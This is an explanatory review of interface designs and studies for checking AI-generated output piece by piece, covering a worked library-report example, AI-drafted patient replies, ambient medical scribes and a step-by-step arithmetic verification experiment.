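# Interfaces for checking AI output piece by piece: incremental display, diffs and spot-checks

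## What users have to check, and why smaller pieces might help

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text, tables and computer code, and some of what they write is wrong. Many products built on them carry a warning about this and leave the checking to the user. Whether users find the mistakes depends partly on their knowledge and patience. It also depends on how much output the interface shows at once, what it shows alongside, and what users have to do before moving on.

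Designers have tried three main ways to make checking easier. An *incremental display* shows output one piece at a time. A *diff* marks the additions and deletions between two versions of a text or file. A *spot-check* covers only part of the output, chosen at random or because it looks risky. A *piece* is whatever the user judges at one time, such as a sentence, a reasoning step, an edit or a command to a computer. Designers reasonably hope that people will catch more errors when they have less to judge at once. Evidence that users like an interface or feel in charge of it is easy to mistake for confirmation, but they may still miss the same errors as before.

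Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this includes being able to spot anomalies, stay aware of the tendency towards *over-reliance* (accepting AI output that is wrong), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, they take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they now take effect on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

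### One wrong figure, shown four ways

Take an invented case. A librarian gives an AI assistant a spreadsheet of loans and asks for a short note to the town council. The assistant writes:

> The library lent 48,200 items between April and June. It lent 40,000 in the previous three months. Lending therefore rose by 20.5%. E-books made up a quarter of the loans. If lending keeps growing at this pace, the library will need another desk assistant by spring.

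The spreadsheet has 44,000 for the earlier quarter. The true rise is 9.5%, and most of the case for another assistant goes with it.

When the note is shown as whole text, the librarian can't tell where to start checking, because all five sentences look equally solid. The arithmetic is also correct, since 48,200 is 20.5% more than 40,000, so testing the percentage on a calculator will reassure her. She finds the mistake only if she opens the spreadsheet and looks up the figure for the earlier quarter.

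With an incremental display, the same note appears one sentence at a time, and she presses a key for the next. The second sentence adds one new figure to look up. Some designs add a *provenance link*, which leads from a statement to the source passage that should support it. Here the link would open the right cell of the spreadsheet and show 44,000 next to 40,000, but she would still have to compare the two.

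*Stepwise generation* can look identical to incremental display on the screen, and people often confuse the two. In stepwise generation, the model stops after each piece and continues only from what the user has accepted or corrected. When the librarian changes 40,000 to 44,000, the model has not yet written the third sentence, and a competent model will now put 9.5% in it. In a plain incremental display, all five sentences existed before she saw the first, so after fixing the second she still has to repair the 20.5% and the desk assistant by hand or ask for a new draft. If people get better results with stepwise generation, part of the gain may come from the better text the model wrote after a correction, rather than from people becoming better at finding errors.

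A diff compares a text with an earlier version, and reading the changes is a good way to find errors when that earlier version was sound. Suppose a colleague had already written the note, with 44,000 and 9.5%, and the librarian only wanted the prose tightened. If the assistant changes 44,000 to 40,000, the diff shows the old figure struck out in red and the new one beside it in green, which is hard to overlook. But if the colleague's draft already had the wrong figure and the assistant leaves it alone, the diff doesn't mark it, and a librarian who reads only the coloured words will miss it.

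For a spot-check, she might pick two of the five sentences at random, which gives the second sentence a 40% chance of being checked. Or she might pick by risk and start with the figure that both the percentage and the recommendation depend on. In this note, picking by risk works much better than picking at random because she can see what depends on what. She couldn't see that in a batch of several hundred notes, and how many to check would become a statistical question.

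### What to measure

To compare these designs, researchers have to decide what to measure. The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that the checker finds. To compute it, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they often use *planted errors*, mistakes that they insert themselves. A *false alarm* is a correct piece that the checker marks as wrong. Researchers need to count false alarms as well, because a checker who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. The *checking workload* is the time and effort it takes to judge one piece, of which researchers can measure only the time with a clock.

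Users can also report which interface they preferred and how much in control they felt. These reports matter to a company that wants people to keep using its product, but they are weak evidence about errors. A librarian who has pressed "accept" five times has had five chances to object, and may feel responsible for the result whether or not she looked up a single number. Users can even prefer the interface that works less well for them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with interfaces that forced people to think before relying on an AI's advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

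How well a study's result generalizes also depends on the share of items that were wrong, which is easy to skip in a methods section. In one part of their experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants solve thirty mazes with a simulated AI adviser that gave a wrong answer on six. That error rate was a good choice because people working alone in the pilot got 83.5% right, so an adviser with 80% accuracy gave nobody a special reason to defer to it or ignore it. The rate was also practical. With only 2% of answers wrong, each participant would need three hundred mazes to see six errors.

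Still, a fifth is a high share of errors, and that share affects how to interpret the other numbers. Someone who accepts every item in such a study detects no errors but scores 80% accuracy, and would score 98% if only 2% of items were wrong. The share of errors also affects how many flags are false alarms. Suppose a checker finds 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. If 20 of 100 items are wrong, the checker catches 14 errors and raises 8 false alarms, so most flags are worth following up. If only 2 are wrong, those figures become 1.4 and 9.8, and seven in eight flags are false alarms.

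That comparison also assumes the person stays equally alert, which is optimistic. Study participants who find a mistake in every fifth item have a reason to keep looking that an office worker who has found none for days lacks. A detection rate from a study with many errors is best treated as the rate for alert users.

### When a check is worth the trouble

The argument for small pieces rests on a piece of bookkeeping. Let *p* be the chance that a piece contains an error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *h* the detection rate and *c* the checking cost. A user who doesn't check expects to lose *p* × *L*. A user who does check expects to lose (1 − *h*) × *p* × *L*, because some errors still slip by, and also spends *c*. The check pays when

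*h* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In a made-up example, a piece has a 5% chance of containing an error (*p*), a missed error leads to 60 minutes of corrections and apologies (*L*), and judging the piece takes 2 minutes (*c*). With a detection rate of 0.7, the check saves 0.7 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.1 minutes on average, slightly more than the 2 minutes it takes. With a detection rate of 0.3, it saves only 0.9 minutes. The break-even detection rate is *c* divided by *p* × *L*, which is two thirds here.

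False alarms make it worse. If she wrongly flags one correct piece in ten, and each false alarm takes 5 minutes to clear up, that adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 minutes, or nearly half a minute per piece, which is more than the margin of a tenth of a minute at *h* = 0.7.

*L* is often much larger than an hour, and then almost any check is worth doing. The same slip in a spreadsheet formula can be harmless in a rough exploration but disastrous in a business decision. *L* is hard for software to estimate because it depends on what the user plans to do next, so users have to estimate it themselves for each piece.

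Cutting the output into pieces doesn't make checking more worthwhile unless something else changes too. If the librarian's five sentences each have a 5% chance of error and each take 2 minutes to check, then checking all of them takes 10 minutes and saves 10.5, the same thin margin as before. A smaller piece is less likely to contain an error, but if the checking time shrinks in proportion, the time saved relative to the time spent stays the same.

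Smaller pieces might help most obviously by raising *h*. One figure with one source beside it may be easier to judge correctly than a page, and raising *h* from 0.3 to 0.7 turns a check that loses time overall into one that saves it. Checking time may also fall faster than the size of the piece, because the user no longer has to work out what needs checking. Pieces also let her spend more time on some claims than on others. If a wrong e-book share would cause her embarrassment equivalent to 2 minutes of lost time, checking it saves 0.07 minutes, and she can skip it. Under stepwise generation, catching an error early also keeps it from being copied into later sentences, which makes the catch more valuable. These claims about people and interfaces don't follow from the arithmetic, but they could be tested.

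### Why its proponents think it works

In *Co-audit*, a Microsoft Research paper, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "co-audit" to any human audit of AI output that has tool support, whether or not the tool itself uses AI. They describe work with an AI system as a cycle of prompt, response and audit. In the audit, the user compares the response with what she wanted, and can conclude that it is fine, that it contains a mistake, or that she asked for the wrong thing. They define a mistake as any part of the response that doesn't match the user's intent, so a summary that leaves out something important counts as one.

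They think tools are necessary because AI output is growing longer and more complex, and because people's old checking habits don't suit it. When people check a colleague's summary, they have some idea of how colleagues go wrong and what this one might be trying to get away with, but an AI's errors have no motive behind them that would help people work out where to look.

One of their examples is a spreadsheet tool named ColDeco. A user asks for a column of initials from people's first, middle and last names, and a language model writes the program. ColDeco lets the user split the program's work into helper columns, each with a description in plain English, so she can check the first two initials before the program adds the third. To guide spot-checks, it also groups the rows by how the program behaved. In this case one group has proper initials and the other has missing values, so she can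 see where to look without reading every row.

Gordon and colleagues add ten design principles. One is to steer the user's attention to the likeliest errors. Another, borrowed from software verification, is that the tool should save users at least as much time as it takes them over an ordinary week, which is the inequality above applied to a week's total use. They also warn against letting a model audit itself, citing the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real and was told they were. The principles came out of a one-day workshop and the discussions that followed. They are sensible proposals from people who build such tools, but the paper doesn't report a test of whether they help users catch more errors.

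In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, argued that when AI generates work and a human verifies it, the speed of the work depends on how quickly they can repeat that loop. He was talking mostly about writing software, and he offered two ways to speed up the loop. The first is to make verification quick with a graphical interface. A change shown in red and green, which the user can accept or reject with one keystroke, is much easier to take in than a description in text. The second is to keep the AI "on the leash". He said a 1,000-line diff is no use to him because, although it arrives instantly, he still has to make sure that the code does the right thing and opens no security holes. In his own work he goes in "small incremental chunks", one concrete thing at a time. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, summarized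 this advice as making verification easy and fast and keeping the AI on a tight leash.

Karpathy also wanted products to have an "autonomy slider". In the code editor Cursor, for example, a programmer can let the AI complete a line, rewrite a selected chunk, change a whole file, or change anything in the project. The slider in effect sets the size of the piece the user has to check, and the user moves it according to how hard the task is.

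This is testimony from an expert practitioner, and many programmers would recognise it. It's also an argument about throughput. Timing the loop doesn't show whether it got faster because the user sees errors sooner or because she has stopped looking for them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Validatory Visualization for Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, took up both ideas and wrote down a cost model. Their subject is visual displays that help people decide whether to accept AI output, and they call human validation the main bottleneck. In the model, each round has a cost for instructing the machine, a cost for waiting and a cost for checking. A round can end with acceptable output, with output that the user fixes by hand, or with nothing usable, in which case she starts another round. The expected total is

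(cost of one round + chance of a hand fix × cost of the fix) ÷ chance that a round ends the job

In an invented example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With the AI, instructing takes 3 minutes, waiting 1 and checking 11, so each round takes 15 minutes. Six rounds in ten give acceptable output, two need a 10-minute fix, and two fail. The expected total is (15 + 0.2 × 10) ÷ 0.8, about 21 minutes. A flawless model would reduce that only to 15, because the user would still have to instruct, wait and check. A better interface that halved the checking time for the flawed model would reduce the total to (9.5 + 2) ÷ 0.8, about 14 minutes, which is slightly less than with the flawless model. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that the interface limits how much a better model can save, and that even a mediocre model can save a lot if the interface is good enough.

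They acknowledge several simplifications. The model combines time, money and mental effort into a single cost and holds it constant from round to round, so nobody in it learns or gets tired. A more important assumption here is that the user's verdict is always right, so nobody accepts bad output (*h* is fixed at 1). The model therefore measures how much a faster check saves, but not whether the check is any good.

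### Cheap checks and honest ones

Two other lines of work deal with that gap. Both grew out of research on explanations, such as highlighted words and written rationales, that designers attach to an AI's advice to help people notice when the advice is bad. The results had been disappointing for years, because people often trusted the AI more when it gave an explanation, even if its advice was wrong.

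Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze, and without further help the user can only believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a path herself. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. They show which words or factors weighed most in the AI's decision, and a person can find those plausible even when the decision is wrong.

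Highlighting a passage can help a reader check an answer, but it can also mislead her. A reader who is shown the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm has checked the answer. But if the phrase "the special effects wowed me" is highlighted in a film review, she may accept that the review is positive, though it ends by calling the film terrible. By this argument, a provenance link is worth having when the linked passage settles the question. It doesn't much matter whether the model actually used that passage, since the user is checking the answer, not how the model produced it.

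Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the pair did better. In 21 of the other 24 it didn't, and in the remaining three the pair also did better with just the AI's answer and confidence score, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanation. The pattern is striking, but they were sorting studies whose results were already published, and "allows verification" leaves room for judgement, so the theory still needs to be tested on new studies.

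Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments that come closer to doing that. They start from the idea that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and many skip checking when it takes as much work as doing the task. In five studies, 731 participants recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a simulated AI suggesting one. When a wrong suggestion came with an explanation, the path in the explanation ran through a wall.

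- In the first study, a highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small mazes or, against the prediction, in medium ones. In large mazes, where solving alone was real work, it reduced it.
- In the second, the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The information was the same and following it was tedious. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path, and no different from having no explanation at all.
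- In the third, an exploratory study, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw that version.
- The fourth paid a bonus of either one cent or fifty cents for each correct maze, and people over-relied less when the bonus was higher.

A fifth study found that people put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to follow.

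The inequality explains most of these results fairly well. The highlighting lowers *c*, the bonus raises *L*, and people check more. By the same reasoning, users deserve less blame for skipping checks, since even a perfect check on a one-cent maze saves only a fraction of a cent. The comparison between highlighted and written paths is the most useful result for interface design, because the two differed only in how hard the explanation was to use.

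These studies support the claim that people check more when checking takes less effort, but they don't show whether dividing up a document reduces that effort, because none of them compared pieces with wholes. The errors were also unusually easy to spot. Each one appeared as a line through a wall, in a task that anyone can judge without training, and participants had already practised with the AI and seen it fail. A wrong figure in a council note has no such visible sign.

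### What division can cost

Each piece that a user has to judge takes attention. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many items in a row, and coding agents that ask permission before every command are the obvious place to measure it. In the worked example, the check was worth doing at a detection rate of 0.7 but not at 0.3. If a user's detection rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over a long session, her checks stop being worth the time partway through. Nothing on the screen shows this, and she keeps clicking at the same pace, possibly faster. Proponents know about the problem. Gordon and colleagues warn that people may give up on a checking tool that gives them too many things to verify, and Zhang and colleagues say that checkpoints in long AI tasks can stop errors from spreading but take time and mental effort when there are too many.

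Splitting output into small pieces can also take away what a person needs to judge them, which Zhang and colleagues call loss of context. In exploratory work, people learn what matters by exploring, so someone who could do the task may still be unable to check the AI's version of it. An analyst who has never explored a dataset, for example, may not know whether the AI's findings are the important ones, however clearly the screen presents each of them. The librarian has a milder version of this problem, because the percentage that should support the sentence about the desk assistant may have scrolled away by the time that sentence appears. Karpathy avoids much of this by working on one concrete thing at a time and choosing pieces that make sense alone, but not every document can be divided that way.

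The hardest objection to checking piece by piece is that an answer can be wrong even when every piece is correct. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a variant of the maze in which the AI must say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. The AI names one and draws a path to it. The user can confirm that every step of that path is legal and still not know whether the answer is right, because that depends on the paths to the other two exits, which she hasn't seen. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help, and that showing only one would not. They haven't tested this, but the reasoning seems sound.

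The council note can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the spreadsheet gives 40,000 as the earlier quarter's total for the main building, while 48,200 covers the main building and the branch. The librarian follows the provenance link for each figure and finds both in the spreadsheet. The mistake is in comparing them, which neither sentence does on its own. Or suppose both totals are right and comparable, but the spreadsheet also records that the library was shut for three weeks in February. Then the growth is mostly due to the closure, which the note leaves out. Incremental display and spot-checks only present sentences that are in the note, and a diff would mark the omission only if an earlier draft had mentioned the closure. The librarian can approve all five sentences, be right about every figure in them, and still send the council a misleading note.

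## Draft replies to patients that arrive ready to send

Patients in the United States can often write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app in the clinic's electronic record system. Primary care doctors get almost 50 such messages a day, according to *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani of the hospital group MedStar Health. To save doctors typing, some record systems now offer replies drafted by a language model. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

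When the doctor opens a patient's message, she sees a complete draft reply alongside it. She can send it unchanged, edit it first, or ignore it and write her own. Sending it unchanged takes the least work. She has to judge the whole reply at once, and the screen doesn't distinguish the polite sentences from the one that names a medicine.

In live pilots, clinicians have not used most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system. Their overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, and better prompts raised it from 12% to 20%. The AI tool also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never got a reply, which gave staff more to read for no benefit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians across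 pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

Usage figures don't show whether doctors reject drafts because they're wrong or because they're wordy, so low use isn't necessarily a sign of healthy caution. The drafts doctors do use are presumably the ones that already sound right to them.

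Doctors also have little time to check the drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and warns that reviewing drafts may cancel it out. Opening a patient's chart to confirm one dose probably takes a doctor at least 20 seconds.

### Twenty doctors, four faulty drafts

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether doctors notice when a draft is wrong. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area, who came from 13 clinical sites, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor reviewed and edited AI drafts answering 18 patient messages and then "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

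- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise the urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The researchers checked whether each error was still there when the doctor sent the message. PcMED Project reports that doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Medical Economics reports that only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis, and that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

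Sending drafts unedited explains only some of the missed errors. If at most nine doctors sent a given faulty draft unedited and at least 13 missed its error, then at least four edited the draft without fixing the error. They may have softened a phrase or added a greeting. A hospital that monitors how often its staff change the drafts could therefore mistake editing for checking.

In the survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced mental workload. Fewer agreed that the drafts were safe to use (75%), empathetic (75%) or accurate (70%). A doctor could reasonably find the drafts helpful, since 14 of the 18 had no planted error. The answers about trust are more worrying. Eighteen doctors said they trusted the drafts and 19 let at least one error through, so at least 17 did both.

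Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations. People tend to rely too much on automation, especially when overworked, and monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. They also read a draft less critically when it agrees with what they expected. Another explanation is functional fixedness, which here means that a doctor who has just read a plausible diagnosis finds it harder to think of a different one. The simulation wasn't designed to separate these causes, but they call for different remedies. If fixedness is the main problem, the draft is appearing too early, and it might help to have the doctor note her own view of the case before seeing the draft. If the main problem is that the drafts are usually right, doctors would probably click through that step without much thought.

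Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that doctors verify them. Highlighting might well have exposed the typo, but it would have done little for the child with ketoacidosis, because the danger in that reply was a missing diagnosis.

### What the simulation leaves open

The study had only 20 doctors, so if five caught an error, the rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The broad finding still holds, since even for an error that 13 of the 20 missed, the plausible miss rate is at least about 41%. But the results are too limited to rank the errors by difficulty, because the study had only one example of each, and the gap between five doctors catching one error and seven catching another could easily be chance.

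The patients were fictitious, which could bias the result in either direction. Doctors who know that nobody will come to harm may read less carefully. The doctors also had no memory of the patients, as family doctors often do. On the other hand, errors were about as common as in the maze experiments (four drafts in 18, or 22%), which should have helped the doctors stay alert. Even so, Biro's team suspected that the run of sound drafts had dulled their attention. If 14 sound drafts can do that in one exercise, months of mostly sound drafts could dull it further.

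The simulation also doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the drafts, because all the doctors worked from drafts and nobody answered the same messages without one. Some of the doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

The study also didn't test a screen that divided the reply into pieces, so it is evidence that doctors miss errors in complete drafts, not that they would miss fewer in divided ones. The four errors suggest that dividing the reply would have mixed results. A doctor who had to approve the medication sentence separately would have had fewer words to read around the typo. A provenance link would suit the vaccination advice, because current official guidance would settle whether it was correct. The other two errors would be harder to catch this way. Every sentence about stomach viruses in the reply to the child's parent could be true, and a doctor approving them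 one by one might be even less likely to ask whether the child has a stomach virus at all.

### Visit notes with a link to the recording

Provenance links are already used in a related product, the ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor reviews the draft and signs it. The note is harder to check than a reply to a message because its source is a whole conversation that has already ended. Without help, the doctor has to rely on memory or search the transcript.

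Abridge, which sells such a scribe, has a feature called Linked Evidence. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that when the doctor highlights any text in the note, the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript. She can then play the original audio. If the note says that a patient takes 10 mg of a blood pressure drug, finding that moment in a fifteen-minute recording could take minutes, while reading the linked passage takes seconds. Because each check is faster, more sentences become worth checking. The audio also lets her catch errors in the transcript, such as "fifteen" heard as "fifty".

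The linked passage settles the question for some errors but not others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions that two of three commercial scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination. The software had rewritten the patient's history as the doctor's findings. A link from "abdomen tender" to the patient saying that her stomach hurts should reveal this error if the doctor notices who is speaking. If the doctor only looks for matching words, the passage will seem to support the note.

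A sentence in the draft can also be wrong even when its link leads to a passage that supports it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists several predictable faults, including keeping a statement that the speaker later corrected. For example, a patient might say she takes 10 mg of a drug, then find the box in her bag ten minutes later and say it's 20. If the draft says 10 mg, the link may well go to her first remark. The review recommends checking drafts specifically for such faults, which here means searching the rest of the transcript for the drug's name.

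### Time and burnout are easier to measure

Links should make checking quicker, but no known study from 2025 or 2026 measures whether doctors find more errors with linked notes than without them. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) argues that responsible use of scribes depends on the assumptions that the reviewing doctor is competent to find errors and actually does the review, and that the published evidence addresses neither. Studies of scribes in use have mostly measured documentation time and workload.

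A typical trial, reported by HealthDay (2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. The main outcome was time spent in notes, and the secondary outcomes included surveys on burnout and the work environment.

Some studies do ask doctors about errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations and other faults. These evaluations are useful for learning what scribes get wrong, but they can't give a detection rate because they don't include the errors that physicians overlooked.

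The most encouraging figure comes from a different technology, automatic speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition is meant to reproduce what someone said, and a misheard word often looks odd on the page. A scribe writes its own sentences, so its mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of the text.

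Raka and colleagues propose to fill the gap with simulated consultations, in which trainees correct notes with planted errors. The trainees would also rate their confidence in their review and compare it with the share of errors they caught. Running the same exercise with links switched on for half the participants would test the links directly. It would need a fixed standard for what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three scribes and found that the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard they applied.

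### No link leads to a missing sentence

Omissions may be both the most common scribe error and the one that links to the transcript handle worst. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents and researchers read out scripts based on 11 real consultations while two commercial scribes took notes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, of which 88 were omissions. A doctor can't highlight a sentence that is missing from the note, and she can search the transcript by keyword only if she already suspects what was left out.

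Biro and colleagues think omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, because noticing them requires recalling the visit, whereas a wrong statement can be recognised on the page. The inbox simulation doesn't clearly support this, since doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors (between a quarter and a third of each), as Fox and colleagues point out. But those doctors had the patient's written message in front of them. A doctor who reviews her notes after several appointments has to rely on memory unless she goes back to the transcript.

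In one test, AI models that checked a note against the transcript were much better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones. Fox and colleagues, whose company uses such AI judges, tested eight judge designs on notes from which they had removed a known fact and on notes where they had added or altered one. They measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, where guessing would give 0.5. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

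Dividing the task worked better than asking whether anything was missing. Software listed the facts in the transcript and checked whether each one appeared in the note. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones, and it named the missing fact. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

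A screen for doctors could also work from the transcript to the note, with a list of facts to tick off, so that an omitted fact would appear as an item to click on. But checking every fact would take a long time. In the same study, a physician who was one of the authors judged 70 items of various kinds in 58 minutes, or about 50 seconds each. The researchers' lists averaged roughly 25 to 33 core facts per consultation, so a full check at that pace would take 21 to 27 minutes. A doctor who had just seen the patient would be faster, but the doctors in MedStar's scribe simulation took less than four and a half minutes to correct a whole note. In practice, the doctor would see only the facts that the software flags as missing, and on the figures above, the software would fail to flag at least six in ten of the notes that have omissions.

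## Solutions to arithmetic problems shown one step at a time

The medical studies leave open whether people catch more errors when the screen divides the text for them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026). They asked university students to judge whether each worked solution to a school arithmetic word problem was correct. Arithmetic suits this test because solutions already come in steps, and students can judge every step without special training.

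The researchers built four versions of the screen:

- Plain text puts the problem, the whole solution and the answer on one page.
- Stepped text shows one step of the solution at a time, with playback buttons to go forward and back.
- Pseudo-code turns each step into a line of a short program and lists the current value of each variable. Buttons run through the lines, but this format doesn't hold back the later steps.
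- The graph draws quantities as boxes and joins them with arrows for the operations, from left to right. It also appears one step at a time.

Unlike plain text, the stepped, pseudo-code and graph formats also keep the problem and a short summary of its numbers in view beside the solution, and give each quantity the same colour wherever it appears. All the solutions were complete before any student saw them, so this is incremental display and not stepwise generation, where the model waits for the user between steps.

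### A bathroom floor in five steps

One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The answer is 50. Here is an invented solution with one error in it:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. In feet, that is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. In feet, that is 120 ÷ 10 = 12.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

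A student using the stepped format sees the first step alone, next to a summary that lists 10 tiles across, 20 tiles along and 6 inches per tile. She checks the step and presses the button for the next. At the fourth step, she has only one division to check. If she doesn't notice at once that a foot has 12 inches, she can go back two steps and see that the solution divides by 12 there. In plain text, the same division is in the middle of a paragraph or two of correct arithmetic.

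Suppose instead that the third step used 10 tiles for the length. The multiplication would be correct, and she would find the mistake by comparing the step with the summary, so the summary and the colours would help her more than seeing one step at a time. Or suppose the solution left out the conversion from inches to feet and gave the area as 60 × 120 = 7,200 square feet. She would notice that this is too large for a bathroom, but with less familiar quantities she could approve every multiplication without noticing that the conversion was missing.

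The planted errors in the experiment came from a collection by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one error of a chosen type. The nine types are calculation errors, counting errors, unit conversion errors, operator errors, formula errors, values that don't match the problem, invented statements, steps that contradict each other, and missing steps. Three people reviewed 180 of the 1,800 rewritten solutions and judged that 92.5% met the specification exactly.

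### What the students caught

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds. They randomly assigned each student to one format. Each student then judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine had a different type of error. Students who called a solution incorrect also had to name the faulty step. They had no time limit but couldn't change a submitted verdict.

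| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format led to higher accuracy than plain text on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly in their share of correct verdicts. None of the pairwise differences in time was significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that the interactive formats are faster or slower to use than plain text. Taking no longer than plain text would still be a good result for an interface that raises the detection rate.

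### How to score 90% without reading

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who clicked "incorrect" ten times would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups scored.

The students evidently didn't do this, but it shows what is wrong with the measure. With nine faulty solutions and one correct one, the share of correct verdicts is

0.9 × detection rate + 0.1 × (1 − false alarm rate)

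The plain-text group's score of 73.5% is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 71%, if no student flagged the correct solution, to 82%, if every student did. The stepped group's 80.6% is consistent with a rate from 78% to 90%. Because these ranges overlap, the verdicts alone can't establish that students caught more errors with the stepped format. The graph group did catch more than the plain-text group, since its range starts at 84%. A format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores, because nearly all the solutions in this set were wrong.

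Asking students to name the faulty step is a sounder measure than asking whether the solution is wrong, because a student who only suspects an error and guesses the step in a solution of four to seven steps will be right 14% to 25% of the time. Li and colleagues gave language models faulty solutions to problems from the same source and asked them to judge each solution and name the first wrong step. LLaMA-2-7B, an old, small model from Meta, called 91.4% of the solutions wrong, a higher rate than the students reached in any format, but identified the first wrong step in only 18.4%. GPT-4's verdicts were only slightly better, with 94.6% called wrong, but it identified the first wrong step in 84.3%.

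On the sounder measure, the other formats outperform plain text by 13 to 19 percentage points instead of 7 to 12. If the percentages refer to all nine faulty solutions, students with plain text located about six of the errors on average, and students with the other formats located seven to eight. The percentages could instead refer only to the solutions that students had called incorrect, but plain text comes last either way.

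This measure doesn't count false alarms, though, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there were about 31 judgments of correct solutions per format. If six of 31 students had wrongly flagged the correct solution, the underlying false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 38%.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, explaining that they wanted every student to see all nine types of error and thought adding nine correct solutions would tire the students. But no student needed to see every type. Showing each student five faulty solutions and five correct ones, with the error types rotated across students, would have kept the session just as short. It would also have been a little closer to ordinary use, where people checking an AI's arithmetic don't expect nearly every answer to be wrong.

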